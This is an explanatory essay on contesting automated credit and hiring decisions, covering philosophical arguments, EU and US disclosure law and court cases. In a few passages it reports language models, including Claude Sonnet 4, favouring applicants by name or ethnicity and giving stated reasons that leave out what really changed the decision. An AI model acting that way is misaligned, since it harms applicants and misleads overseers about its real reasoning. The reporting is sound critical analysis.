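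The employer would need the same model version and prompt that it used to screen her. Even then, the test would cover only the names the employer tried, and her college or writing style might still have counted against her. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of recruitment models that found small biases linked to names, warns that its results don't certify any model as fair for hiring.

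## Justifying a decision and contesting it

A justification gives reasons that show a decision to be right by the applicable standards, and those reasons may have nothing to do with what caused the decision. An employer that reruns a résumé under a different name is looking for the cause of a rejection, whereas the rejected applicant usually wants to know whether it was right. Suppose a loan officer refuses a man because she dislikes his accent, and then learns that he is bankrupt. Only the bankruptcy could justify the refusal, even though it played no part in causing it.

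A decision can also have an accurate explanation but no justification. The hypothetical lender refused the applicant because a missed payment on her record took her below its cut-off. If the payment was someone else's, it still explains the refusal but doesn't justify it.

A rejected loan applicant has two ways to get a different answer. Recourse means changing her circumstances, for example by paying off card debt, so that the lender approves her next time. Contestation means challenging the decision as mistaken, with evidence that should get it reversed. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the two require different information. For recourse she needs to know about facts she can change, but facts she can't change, such as her race or age, may be more useful for contesting a decision, because a lender often has no right to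 use them. Advice on recourse also assumes that the decision was right, so by following it she can end up making up for the lender's mistake.

### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and he can't defend himself because he never learns the rules. For Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, opaque models can put people in a similar position. In Washington, D.C., the school system used a scoring model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

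1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected.
2. This interest is especially weighty in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid.
3. Opaque rules and models threaten it.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
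5. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. People therefore have a right to demand explanations from such institutions.

The abilities in premise 1 depend on each other. Spending two years building a credit record makes little sense if a lender can record a default by mistake and nobody will correct it.

Premise 2 keeps the right from applying to every club and shop. Vredenburgh includes private firms if they control something people can hardly do without. Many lenders and employers plausibly meet that condition, but she leaves open how many decisions in the labour market require an explanation.

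Premise 4 is easier to doubt, because evidence of wrongdoing might be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint without getting an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't see what the score meant. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

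This reply is at least as good an argument for free legal help as for explanations. But a lawyer also needs some information about the decision, and Behm had that only because a friend tipped him off.

Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to state the rule they apply and their main reasons for it, so that people can object to the rule or to how someone applied it. She also wants decision-makers to describe what generally causes the outcome they care about, such as what helps borrowers repay, so that people can plan. The invented lender might say that it requires an 80% chance of repayment because a default costs it four times what a good loan earns. It might add that it counts missed payments because people who have missed one are more likely to default.

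She accepts that tailoring explanations to each person would cost too much, and that a cheap, general explanation might be useless. She proposes that decision-makers describe their rules in broad terms, and that experts help people use these descriptions free of charge. A broad description can reveal a mistake. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly through the year, so it produced mistaken debt notices for people with seasonal work. Anyone who knew about that assumption could see what had gone wrong.

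A decision rule is easy to describe when it is a points table. For complex models, Vredenburgh suggests that the decision-maker make decisions with the complex model and explain them with a simpler one. Rudin's objection applies, since the simpler model must be wrong about some applicants. Vredenburgh says that false explanations are useless or harmful, so her solution works only if the simpler model is right about the applicant who is asking.

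### Objections and replies

According to Huang and Grote's summary, Taylor (2024) argues that a right to explanation would demand far more openness than people expect of service industries, government or even good science. Taylor also doubts that explanations of algorithms capture the facts that made the difference. The summary also covers a paper Grote co-wrote, Grote and Paulo (2025), which argues that laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret such explanations. Taylor would instead assess a model's effects on society, and Grote and Paulo would have independent institutions establish that the model is safe, as in medicine.

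The point about laypeople is a stronger objection to Shapley values than to Vredenburgh's proposal, which calls for rules and reasons in ordinary language and for expert help. Huang and Grote also reply that the critics' alternatives leave individuals with no way to act for themselves. An independent institution could correctly certify the invented lender's formula as accurate and fair without discovering that another person's missed payment was on the applicant's record. The applicant is the person most likely to notice that error, but she only needs to see the facts on her file to do so, and those are much easier to provide than the explanation Vredenburgh has in mind.

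Cordasco and Véliz argue in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that to help people stand up for themselves, an explanation must be true and outsiders must be able to check it. But insisting on such explanations, they say, would worsen decisions in which people discover the criteria only as they go along. Choosing the first designer for a new company might be an example. Ordinary consumer lending seems very different, since a lender knows what it wants to predict.

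Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in particular cases. Karlan and Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that in most cases people have no such right.

### Górski's case for justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, agrees that lenders owe applicants reasons but thinks technical explanations are the wrong kind of reason. He calls them a "regulatory fiction" when they stand alone, because a lender can formally comply with a transparency duty without giving the applicant anything she can use.

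Górski relies on a distinction between the context of discovery, or how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, or the reasons that support it. A judge has to state the facts, the law and the argument that connects them, but she doesn't have to describe the mental process that led her to the decision. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't simply write that the expert has decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on an outside credit score should meet the same standard.

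A justification would therefore set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument from these to the result. The invented lender might write that, according to its records, the applicant has missed one payment and uses 60% of her credit limit. It might also write that about 69 of every 100 borrowers with similar records repay, and that it lends only where it expects at least 80 of every 100 to repay. She could then dispute each statement, starting with the missed payment.

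Górski's evidence that technical explanations fail consumers is fairly thin. The studies he describes include his own work with lawyers, who found highlighted passages of text quite unlike the arguments they were used to. Loan applicants reading about their own finances might do better. He also says that formulas and weights are no use to consumers, but SCHUFA's points let a tenant work out how moving house will affect her score.

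A bigger risk is that the lender will write a good justification for a decision it made on other grounds. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with logical rules as a safeguard because they can state falsehoods. But a language model can make a reasonable case for either answer, as Claude 4 Sonnet did when it recommended "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. A justification restrains a lender only if the lender applies the same reasons to everyone, and checking that requires evidence about how the model really decides.

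### What makes a decision wrong

An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know what would count as a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König define this in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact the decision-maker cares about. If y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who wouldn't, the normatively correct decision is

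d* = y

Nobody knows y when the lender decides, so the lender has to go by probability. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability of repayment, p, given the applicant's true facts, x, and the lender's cut-off, τ:

d(x) = 1 (approve) if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 (refuse)

The actual decision uses the model's estimate, p̂, and the facts on file, x̃, and either could be wrong:

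d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

If the refused applicant's file is accurate and her true probability of repaying is 0.69, refusing her and everyone like her is epistemically correct. The refusal is also normatively incorrect for the 69 in every 100 who would have repaid, but none of them can easily show that she would have.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability. The table lists them from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest.

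| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true facts warrant approval | Wrong data, or disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | Counterfactuals or Anchors |
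| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for someone similar | LIME |

An error about someone similar is not enough to reverse a decision, because most models are wrong about somebody.

### Why explanations reveal only nearby errors

An explanation suggests an error when it conflicts with something the applicant has good reason to believe. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even if her belief is correct, the conflict proves only that the model is wrong about someone like her.

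She might believe that very similar people should get the same decision. In the researchers' German credit example, a decision tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. If both versions deserve the same answer, the tree is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. (It was also a poor model. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.)

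In an example based on one in the paper, a lender has a cut-off of 0.5, and its model doubles every true probability below that. An applicant with a true probability of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. Another with a true probability of 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved. The refused applicant can rightly complain of inconsistency, but the lender should have refused both.

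She might also believe that a fact should push the score in only one direction. For the same German applicant, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight, so asking for more money counted in the applicant's favour. If LIME's simple model fits closely enough, a weight with the wrong sign proves that some of the lending model's probabilities for similar applicants are wrong, but they could all still be on the right side of the cut-off. Suppose asking for a larger loan lowers the true probability of repayment from 0.60 to 0.52, while the lending model's estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.80, the lending model gets the direction wrong but correctly refuses both requests.

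Anchors, a method by the developers of LIME, looks for a few conditions that nearly always settle the model's decision for similar people. In the German data, a second tree refused everyone with certain kinds of current account and a loan term over 31.5 months. The researchers compared this with a rule that people with long loans and enough savings should be approved. Ten people in the training data met both sets of conditions. If the savings rule is right, the tree was wrong about those ten. This doesn't help an applicant without enough savings, and an applicant who has them can show that her refusal was wrong from the savings rule alone, without the anchor.

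### Stronger grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues think other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision under the lender's own standards. The clearest is proof that the data are wrong. If the applicant can prove that the missed payment isn't hers, her z rises from 0.8 to 1.5 and her probability rises from 0.69 to 0.82, which is above the cut-off. The lender should then reverse its refusal. To uphold the refusal, it would have to deny that its model gives the right answer for her correct data, which would cast doubt on its other decisions too.

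Some errors don't change the result. If the lender had recorded the applicant's income as 40 instead of 45, and everything else on file was correct, fixing the error would raise her probability to only 0.72. The researchers want applicants to find out which errors matter by seeing the facts on their file and trying a limited number of alternatives on the model.

Disagreement between equally good models is harder to assess. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models by the same process, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If she should be refused, 30 models are wrong, and if she should be approved, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this minimum always equals the smaller of the two shares.

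Their proof concerns the process of picking a model, not the resulting refusal. If refusing the applicant was right, the model in use got it right, however many others would have got it wrong. A 70–30 split seems to justify a second look but not automatic approval. The case for reversal is much stronger when most of the models would approve her and the lender has no good reason to prefer the one it used.

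An applicant may also have overruling evidence, meaning facts the model never considered that would change the decision. The invented lender's formula doesn't include savings. If the applicant has enough savings to cover every repayment, her chance of repaying may well be above 0.80, even if 0.69 is right for people about whom the lender knows only the three facts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. But the lender has no formula for savings, so she would have to persuade a person that hers are enough to change the decision.

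The researchers also offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. The claim is true for a cut-off of 0.5 but can fail at 0.80. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.82 chance of repaying. The lender approves them all, and 18 default. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a 0.88 chance of repaying and 50 with a 0.76 chance. The lender approves the first 50, of whom six default, and refuses the others, of whom 38 would have repaid. It now makes 44 wrong decisions instead of 18.

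The lender is still better off. If a good loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, its profit rises from 10 to 20. More evidence can therefore help a lender while leading it to reject more people who would have repaid. An applicant who can choose whether to submit evidence is better off than one whose lender collects more evidence about everyone.

### Getting a decision reviewed

Huang and Grote set a lower bar for contestability. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, rather than enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the German applicant whose result depended on asking for 38 more might have a good case.

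They are also more hopeful about counterfactuals, at least for discrimination. If a job applicant can show that the software would have offered her an interview had she been white, with everything else the same, she has grounds to demand a review. She has those grounds even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got her the interview.

She may never see that counterfactual, though, because the employer can choose which ones to reveal. The number to check also grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A Black woman might get the same rejection if she were white or if she were a man, but an interview if she were a white man. Two characteristics with two values each give three alternatives to check, and five give 31.

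Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find errors in data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank sent her a counterfactual about that ratio, she could find the error by calculating that her real ratio was already low enough. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about something else. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record.

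Other mistakes take specialist knowledge to spot. In another of their examples, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet could help him contest the prediction if he knew enough medicine to see the mistake.

Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to be able to ask a model their own questions, with help from a case worker. Kyle Behm could have asked what would have happened if his personality score had been better. The number of questions would have to be limited, because the answers could reveal the model or other people's data. Case workers would also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is acceptable. Neither they nor Freiesleben and colleagues tested their proposals on real applicants.

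### Challenging the lender's own standards

Freiesleben and colleagues judge lenders only by the lenders' own standards. This is practical, since most disputes never reach a court and a lender can hardly object to following its own rules. But they acknowledge that this approach leaves out ethical objections. If race helped to predict default, an epistemically correct decision could depend on race, and under their definitions alone, the applicant would have no ground to object. Huang and Grote also let the applicant appeal to law or morality.

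The cut-off is also a standard that someone chose. A lender with a cut-off of 0.99 could refuse nearly everyone and be epistemically correct each time. The refused applicant might reasonably ask why a 69% chance of repaying isn't good enough. If the lender answers that a default costs four times what a good loan earns, someone could check that claim.

Her individual complaint is still a poor way to change the cut-off. Lowering it only for people who complain would be unfair to everyone else, and lowering it for everyone would lead to more defaults, which other borrowers might pay for through higher interest rates. Regulators, courts and consumer groups seem better placed to challenge such rules, as vzbv did when it published complaints about SCHUFA's criteria. An individual should still be able to object that the lender used a fact it had no right to use, because that objection doesn't require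 an exception for her.

Vredenburgh's account also covers having a say in the rules. She doesn't think people generally have a claim to equal influence over private organisations, but she thinks they have an interest in those organisations taking their interests into account. In MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, which opaque systems may make impossible. It is debatable whether a single lender governs anyone, but a credit bureau as large as SCHUFA arguably comes close.

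## What the law requires lenders and employers to disclose

Vredenburgh argues for a moral right to explanation. European and American law already give a version of this right to people who are refused credit. Job applicants get less, especially in the United States. The table lists the main disclosure duties.

| Law | Who must disclose | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Anyone who makes a fully automated decision about her | If she asks, an account of how her data led to the result |
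| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | A lender that uses automated processing | Notice of this if it refuses her and, if she asks, an explanation and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | A lender or employer that uses a high-risk AI system | If she asks, the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | A lender that refuses her | The main reasons |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | A lender or employer that uses an outside report on her | Notice of the report and access to it |

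These duties concern process evidence. None of them clearly gives an applicant the right to learn how often the model is wrong, overall or about people like her.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 prohibits, in principle, fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. Even then, she must be able to have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

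The credit bureau SCHUFA argued that these rules did not apply to it because it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. It made this argument in a dispute with a woman known as OQ. A lender had denied her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. In 2018 she complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

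In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted "decision" broadly. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, which met this test.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation from the lender but not from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which has that information.

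The Court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Suppose a bureau gives 100 applicants a low score. A bank that refuses 97 of them is clearly relying on it, but one that reads their payslips and refuses only 60 may not be. The bureau could then argue that its score was just one piece of advice, and an applicant would struggle to disprove this because she sees only her own case.

The judgment also didn't require SCHUFA to tell her how accurate its scores are. The GDPR's preamble calls for appropriate statistical methods and steps to reduce errors, and German law required scoring data to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction. But a company can meet such requirements by satisfying a regulator, without showing the applicant any results.

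### A phone contract for €10 a month

The next case settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic behind the assessment, but the bureau refused, citing trade secrets.

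In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the bureau had broken the law by telling CK little more than that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the bureau provided nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had already done enough, and CK went to court again.

That court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least four things:

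- the personal data that the bureau had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different people get the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the score the bureau had shown her indicated very good credit standing, although the phone company had refused her for bad credit standing.

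In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". The credit bureau must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person it assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. The description must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The bureau must provide this explanation even when the calculation is complex.

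The judges reasoned that the right is meant to let CK give her point of view and contest the decision, which she can't do if she doesn't understand the reasons for it. A formula she can't follow would therefore be little use to her, even if it were complete and correct. This partly answers Górski's complaint that lenders can comply with transparency duties without giving applicants anything useful. But the judges held only that a formula is not enough, and an adviser helping CK might well want it, as the expert did.

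The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For the invented lender, an adequate letter might read: "We used your income, the share of your credit limit in use and your missed payments. We would have approved you if you had missed no payments or used half as much credit." A letter that mentioned only credit use would be true but probably wouldn't satisfy the ruling, because the applicant couldn't tell that the lender had also counted a missed payment. The ruling therefore limits a lender's freedom to choose the counterfactual that suits it.

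The invented lender can easily give an explanation that is both accurate and brief. This is harder for a lender whose model has 800 trees, since a short summary may misrepresent the model. The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible summary is not enough. But the judges didn't say how closely a summary must match the model or how to measure the match. They have given lenders a legal reason to prefer models simple enough to read, without requiring lenders to use them.

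The same problem arises in hiring, since the GDPR's preamble lists recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. An employer might send a rejected applicant the reasons its language model wrote. These would be easy to understand, but Karvonen and Marks's tests showed that such reasons can leave out what actually changed the decision.

CK could tell something was wrong because the bureau told her she had a very good score, yet the phone company had refused her. The judges held that the bureau must explain the difference between the result it gave her and the one it gave the phone company. If the bureau had sent her a false explanation consistent with the refusal, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

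### Trade secrets and delays

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't settle the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see.

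This is a sensible answer to opacity that comes from deliberate secrecy, but it works only if the authority has staff who can read the model and the applicant is willing to start a case. In CK's case, which concerned a contract worth €120 a year, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the European one. Even then she didn't have her explanation, because, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out, the Court interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the national court.

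### New rights for borrowers

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This leaves a large gap, because a lender can argue that the rules don't apply if a loan officer looks at the score before refusing someone.

A newer law narrows this gap for consumer loans. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), known as the Consumer Credit Directive, applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The loan officer's part in the decision therefore doesn't remove the borrower's rights. She can ask the lender for three things:

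- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to give her own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision

If the lender refuses her, it must tell her so without delay. Where applicable, it must also tell her that it used automated processing, that she has a right to have a person assess her case, and how to contest the decision. She gets an explanation only if she asks for one, but she at least learns that she can ask.

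The word "risks" might require lenders to disclose more than the drafters intended. One risk of automated scoring is that it wrongly refuses people who would repay, so a borrower could argue that the lender must tell her how often this happens. If courts agreed, she would get outcome evidence as well. But the directive doesn't define "risks", and a lender could instead give a general statement that software makes mistakes.

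Article 18 also doesn't specify grounds for reversing a decision. Suppose a reviewer at the invented lender checks the applicant's file, gets 0.69 again and confirms the refusal. The lender has carried out a review, but the review would have helped the applicant only if the reviewer had looked into the missed payment. The article's main aim is to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. It allows a lender to lend only when repayment is likely, but doesn't require it to lend even then.

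Some of the article's rules govern what goes into a model. The assessment must be based on relevant and accurate information about the borrower's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It can't use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, or data from social networks, and it can't depend entirely on credit history. Time at an address earns points in the 2026 SCHUFA score, but it is debatable whether that counts as a financial or economic circumstance. Lenders must also document their procedures, which gives a supervisor records to inspect.

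The directive has applied since 20 November 2026 through each member state's own laws. It removes the old €200 minimum for the loans it covers and raises the maximum from €75,000 to €100,000, according to The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). In Germany, the new rules also cover "buy now, pay later" offers, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026). Many people who use those offers may not realise that anyone is assessing their credit.

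### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that screen job applicants. The lender or employer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

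The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right. It therefore adds little for consumers who can use the Consumer Credit Directive, or for job applicants whom the GDPR covers because software rejected them without human involvement. It matters more when a recruiter rejects an applicant after looking at a score, because the decision isn't fully automated and the GDPR's right may not apply. Hiring also has no equivalent of the credit directive. Many applicants could be in this position, since employers often say their tools only advise recruiters.

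The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the first of them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so its starting date is debatable, but applicants probably shouldn't count on it before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing a loan in the United States

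For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific main reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't give "you failed to reach the required score" as the reason.

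If the lender uses a scoring model, the reasons it gives her must be factors the model scored, and it can't leave out a main one. But the official commentary doesn't require it to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The invented lender could therefore write just "share of credit limit used" and "missed payments". She would then know what to check, but not that correcting the missed payment alone would get her the loan. She would learn more from an explanation that met the European ruling, though she would have to ask for it.

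The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving accurate, specific reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders against just choosing the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason to give.

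The circulars only gave the bureau's reading of the law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on whether the bureau stands by its guidance. A lender with an opaque model still has to identify the main reasons for its decision.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants correct errors in the data. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit bureau's report must name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. The refused applicant could then find the missed payment that isn't hers and ask the bureau to investigate.

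### Dropping a test of results

From 1977, Regulation B also referred to a test of results, called the effects test. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the test as prohibiting practices that looked neutral but harmed protected groups disproportionately, which lawyers call disparate impact. A lender could defend such a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't meet as well.

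The CFPB removed the disparate-impact test effective 21 July 2026. The regulation now states that the Act does not authorise liability for disparate impact, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, but the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Venable notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact when it supervised lenders and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

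The duty to give reasons appears to be unchanged. The abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists three subjects of the amendment: disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Adverse action notices are not among them. The bureau also couldn't abolish the duty by changing its regulation, because Congress wrote the duty into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

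The regulation still requires process evidence about each refusal, but it no longer treats unequal results alone as a possible violation. Suppose the invented lender gets 500 applications from each of two ethnic groups. It approves 350 (70%) from one group and 250 (50%) from the other, so the ratio of the approval rates is 0.71. Under the effects test, that gap could have led a regulator to ask whether the lender needed its rule and whether another rule would work as well with a smaller gap.

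Each of the 400 refusal letters correctly gives high credit use, a low income or a missed payment as the reason. An applicant can't learn about the gap from her own letter, because it exists only across all the letters. Someone who collected all 400 would still need to know which group each applicant belonged to, and Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about race except for certain loans, such as mortgages.

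In Alcarva's comparison of credit models, anyone could have used the logistic regression's weights to write accurate refusal letters, but a different training method produced a smaller gap between groups and better predictions. A lender that only has to explain refusals one at a time might never look for that alternative.

Supporters of the change argue that a test of results pushes lenders to consider group membership in order to produce similar approval rates across groups, which can itself be discrimination. They believe a lender treats people fairly if it applies the same relevant criteria to everyone, even if approval rates differ. The duty to give reasons fits this approach well because it makes lenders state their criteria, so a lender that refused people mainly because of their postcodes would have to say so.

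A rule aimed at direct evidence of intent will usually miss discrimination that nobody intended. A language model can treat loan applicants differently by ethnicity even when no lender has asked it to, as Claude Sonnet 4 did. An investigator would find no memo or email showing intent, and the model's stated reasons would look legitimate. Comparing results is one of the few ways to notice such a bias.

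Lenders can't safely ignore their results yet. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* argues that this reading contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators, including the bureau. Home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can sue for disparate impact under it.

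### What American employers have to disclose

No general federal law requires American employers to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, as lenders must. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment discrimination law in 1991, so applicants can sue over unequal results.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's software and says he was rejected every time. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

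Mobley had no stated reason for his rejections, so he had to argue from the pattern of results and from clues. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no recruiter read the application. In July 2024 a federal court in California let much of the case go ahead, on the theory that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, but neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

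In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each one suits the job, without letting the applicants see it. Their case doesn't depend on showing bias. Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide.

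The applicants argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers reports used for employment as well as credit. An employer that wants such a report must tell the applicant in writing and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy of it and a summary of her rights, so she has a chance to correct mistakes.

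If the courts accept this argument, the 1970 Act would give job applicants much of what refused borrowers already have. Before a rejection became final, an applicant could see what an outside vendor had reported about her, though she still might not learn how the vendor had calculated her score. An applicant whose employer had built its own screening tool would gain nothing, because the Act covers only reports from outside the company.

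Regulations under California's privacy law go further. Larger businesses that use automated tools for hiring and other significant decisions must notify people before using such a tool and, if asked, explain its logic and how they used its output. Businesses already using these tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The duties apply only if the tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so an employer can avoid them by involving a recruiter who knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other information and has the authority to change the result.

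A second set of California regulations, in force since October 2025, deals with results. It applies the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools and requires employers to keep the related records for four years. Courts can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, which gives employers a reason to collect evidence about outcomes, but they don't have to show that evidence to rejected applicants. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to publish a summary of their bias audits.

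## Checking that the stated process was followed

A refused applicant who gets a clear description of the lender's rule still can't tell whether the lender followed it. Suppose the invented lender describes its three inputs accurately but also subtracts 0.5 from z for applicants from certain postcodes. An applicant could recalculate her score and notice the difference only if the lender had published its exact weights.

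In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue that even full disclosure can leave doubt about whether the stated process was followed. A lender may have changed its model by the time anyone reads the published version, and nobody can reproduce a decision that depended on an unrecorded random number. They want decision-makers to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that an announced set of rules was applied consistently in every case. Their method lets a lender prove this while keeping the rules secret.

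### Sealing the rule in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets a lender commit to a model without revealing it. The lender applies a mathematical function to the model and a secret random number, called the opening key, and publishes the short code that results. Nobody can work out the model from the code. If a court later orders the lender to hand over the model and the key, anyone can check that they match the code, and the lender can't find a different model that also matches.

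A commitment doesn't show that the lender used the sealed model on anyone. For that, Kroll and colleagues add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. In a standard example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer, and so who pays for lunch, without either learning how much the other has. For a loan, the scheme has four steps:

1. Before it takes applications, the lender publishes A, a commitment to its model.
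2. For each application, it makes B, a commitment to the applicant's data, and C, a commitment to the decision.
3. It attaches a proof that the model in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C.
4. Anyone can check the proof, and if the applicant challenges the decision, a court can order the lender to open the commitments.

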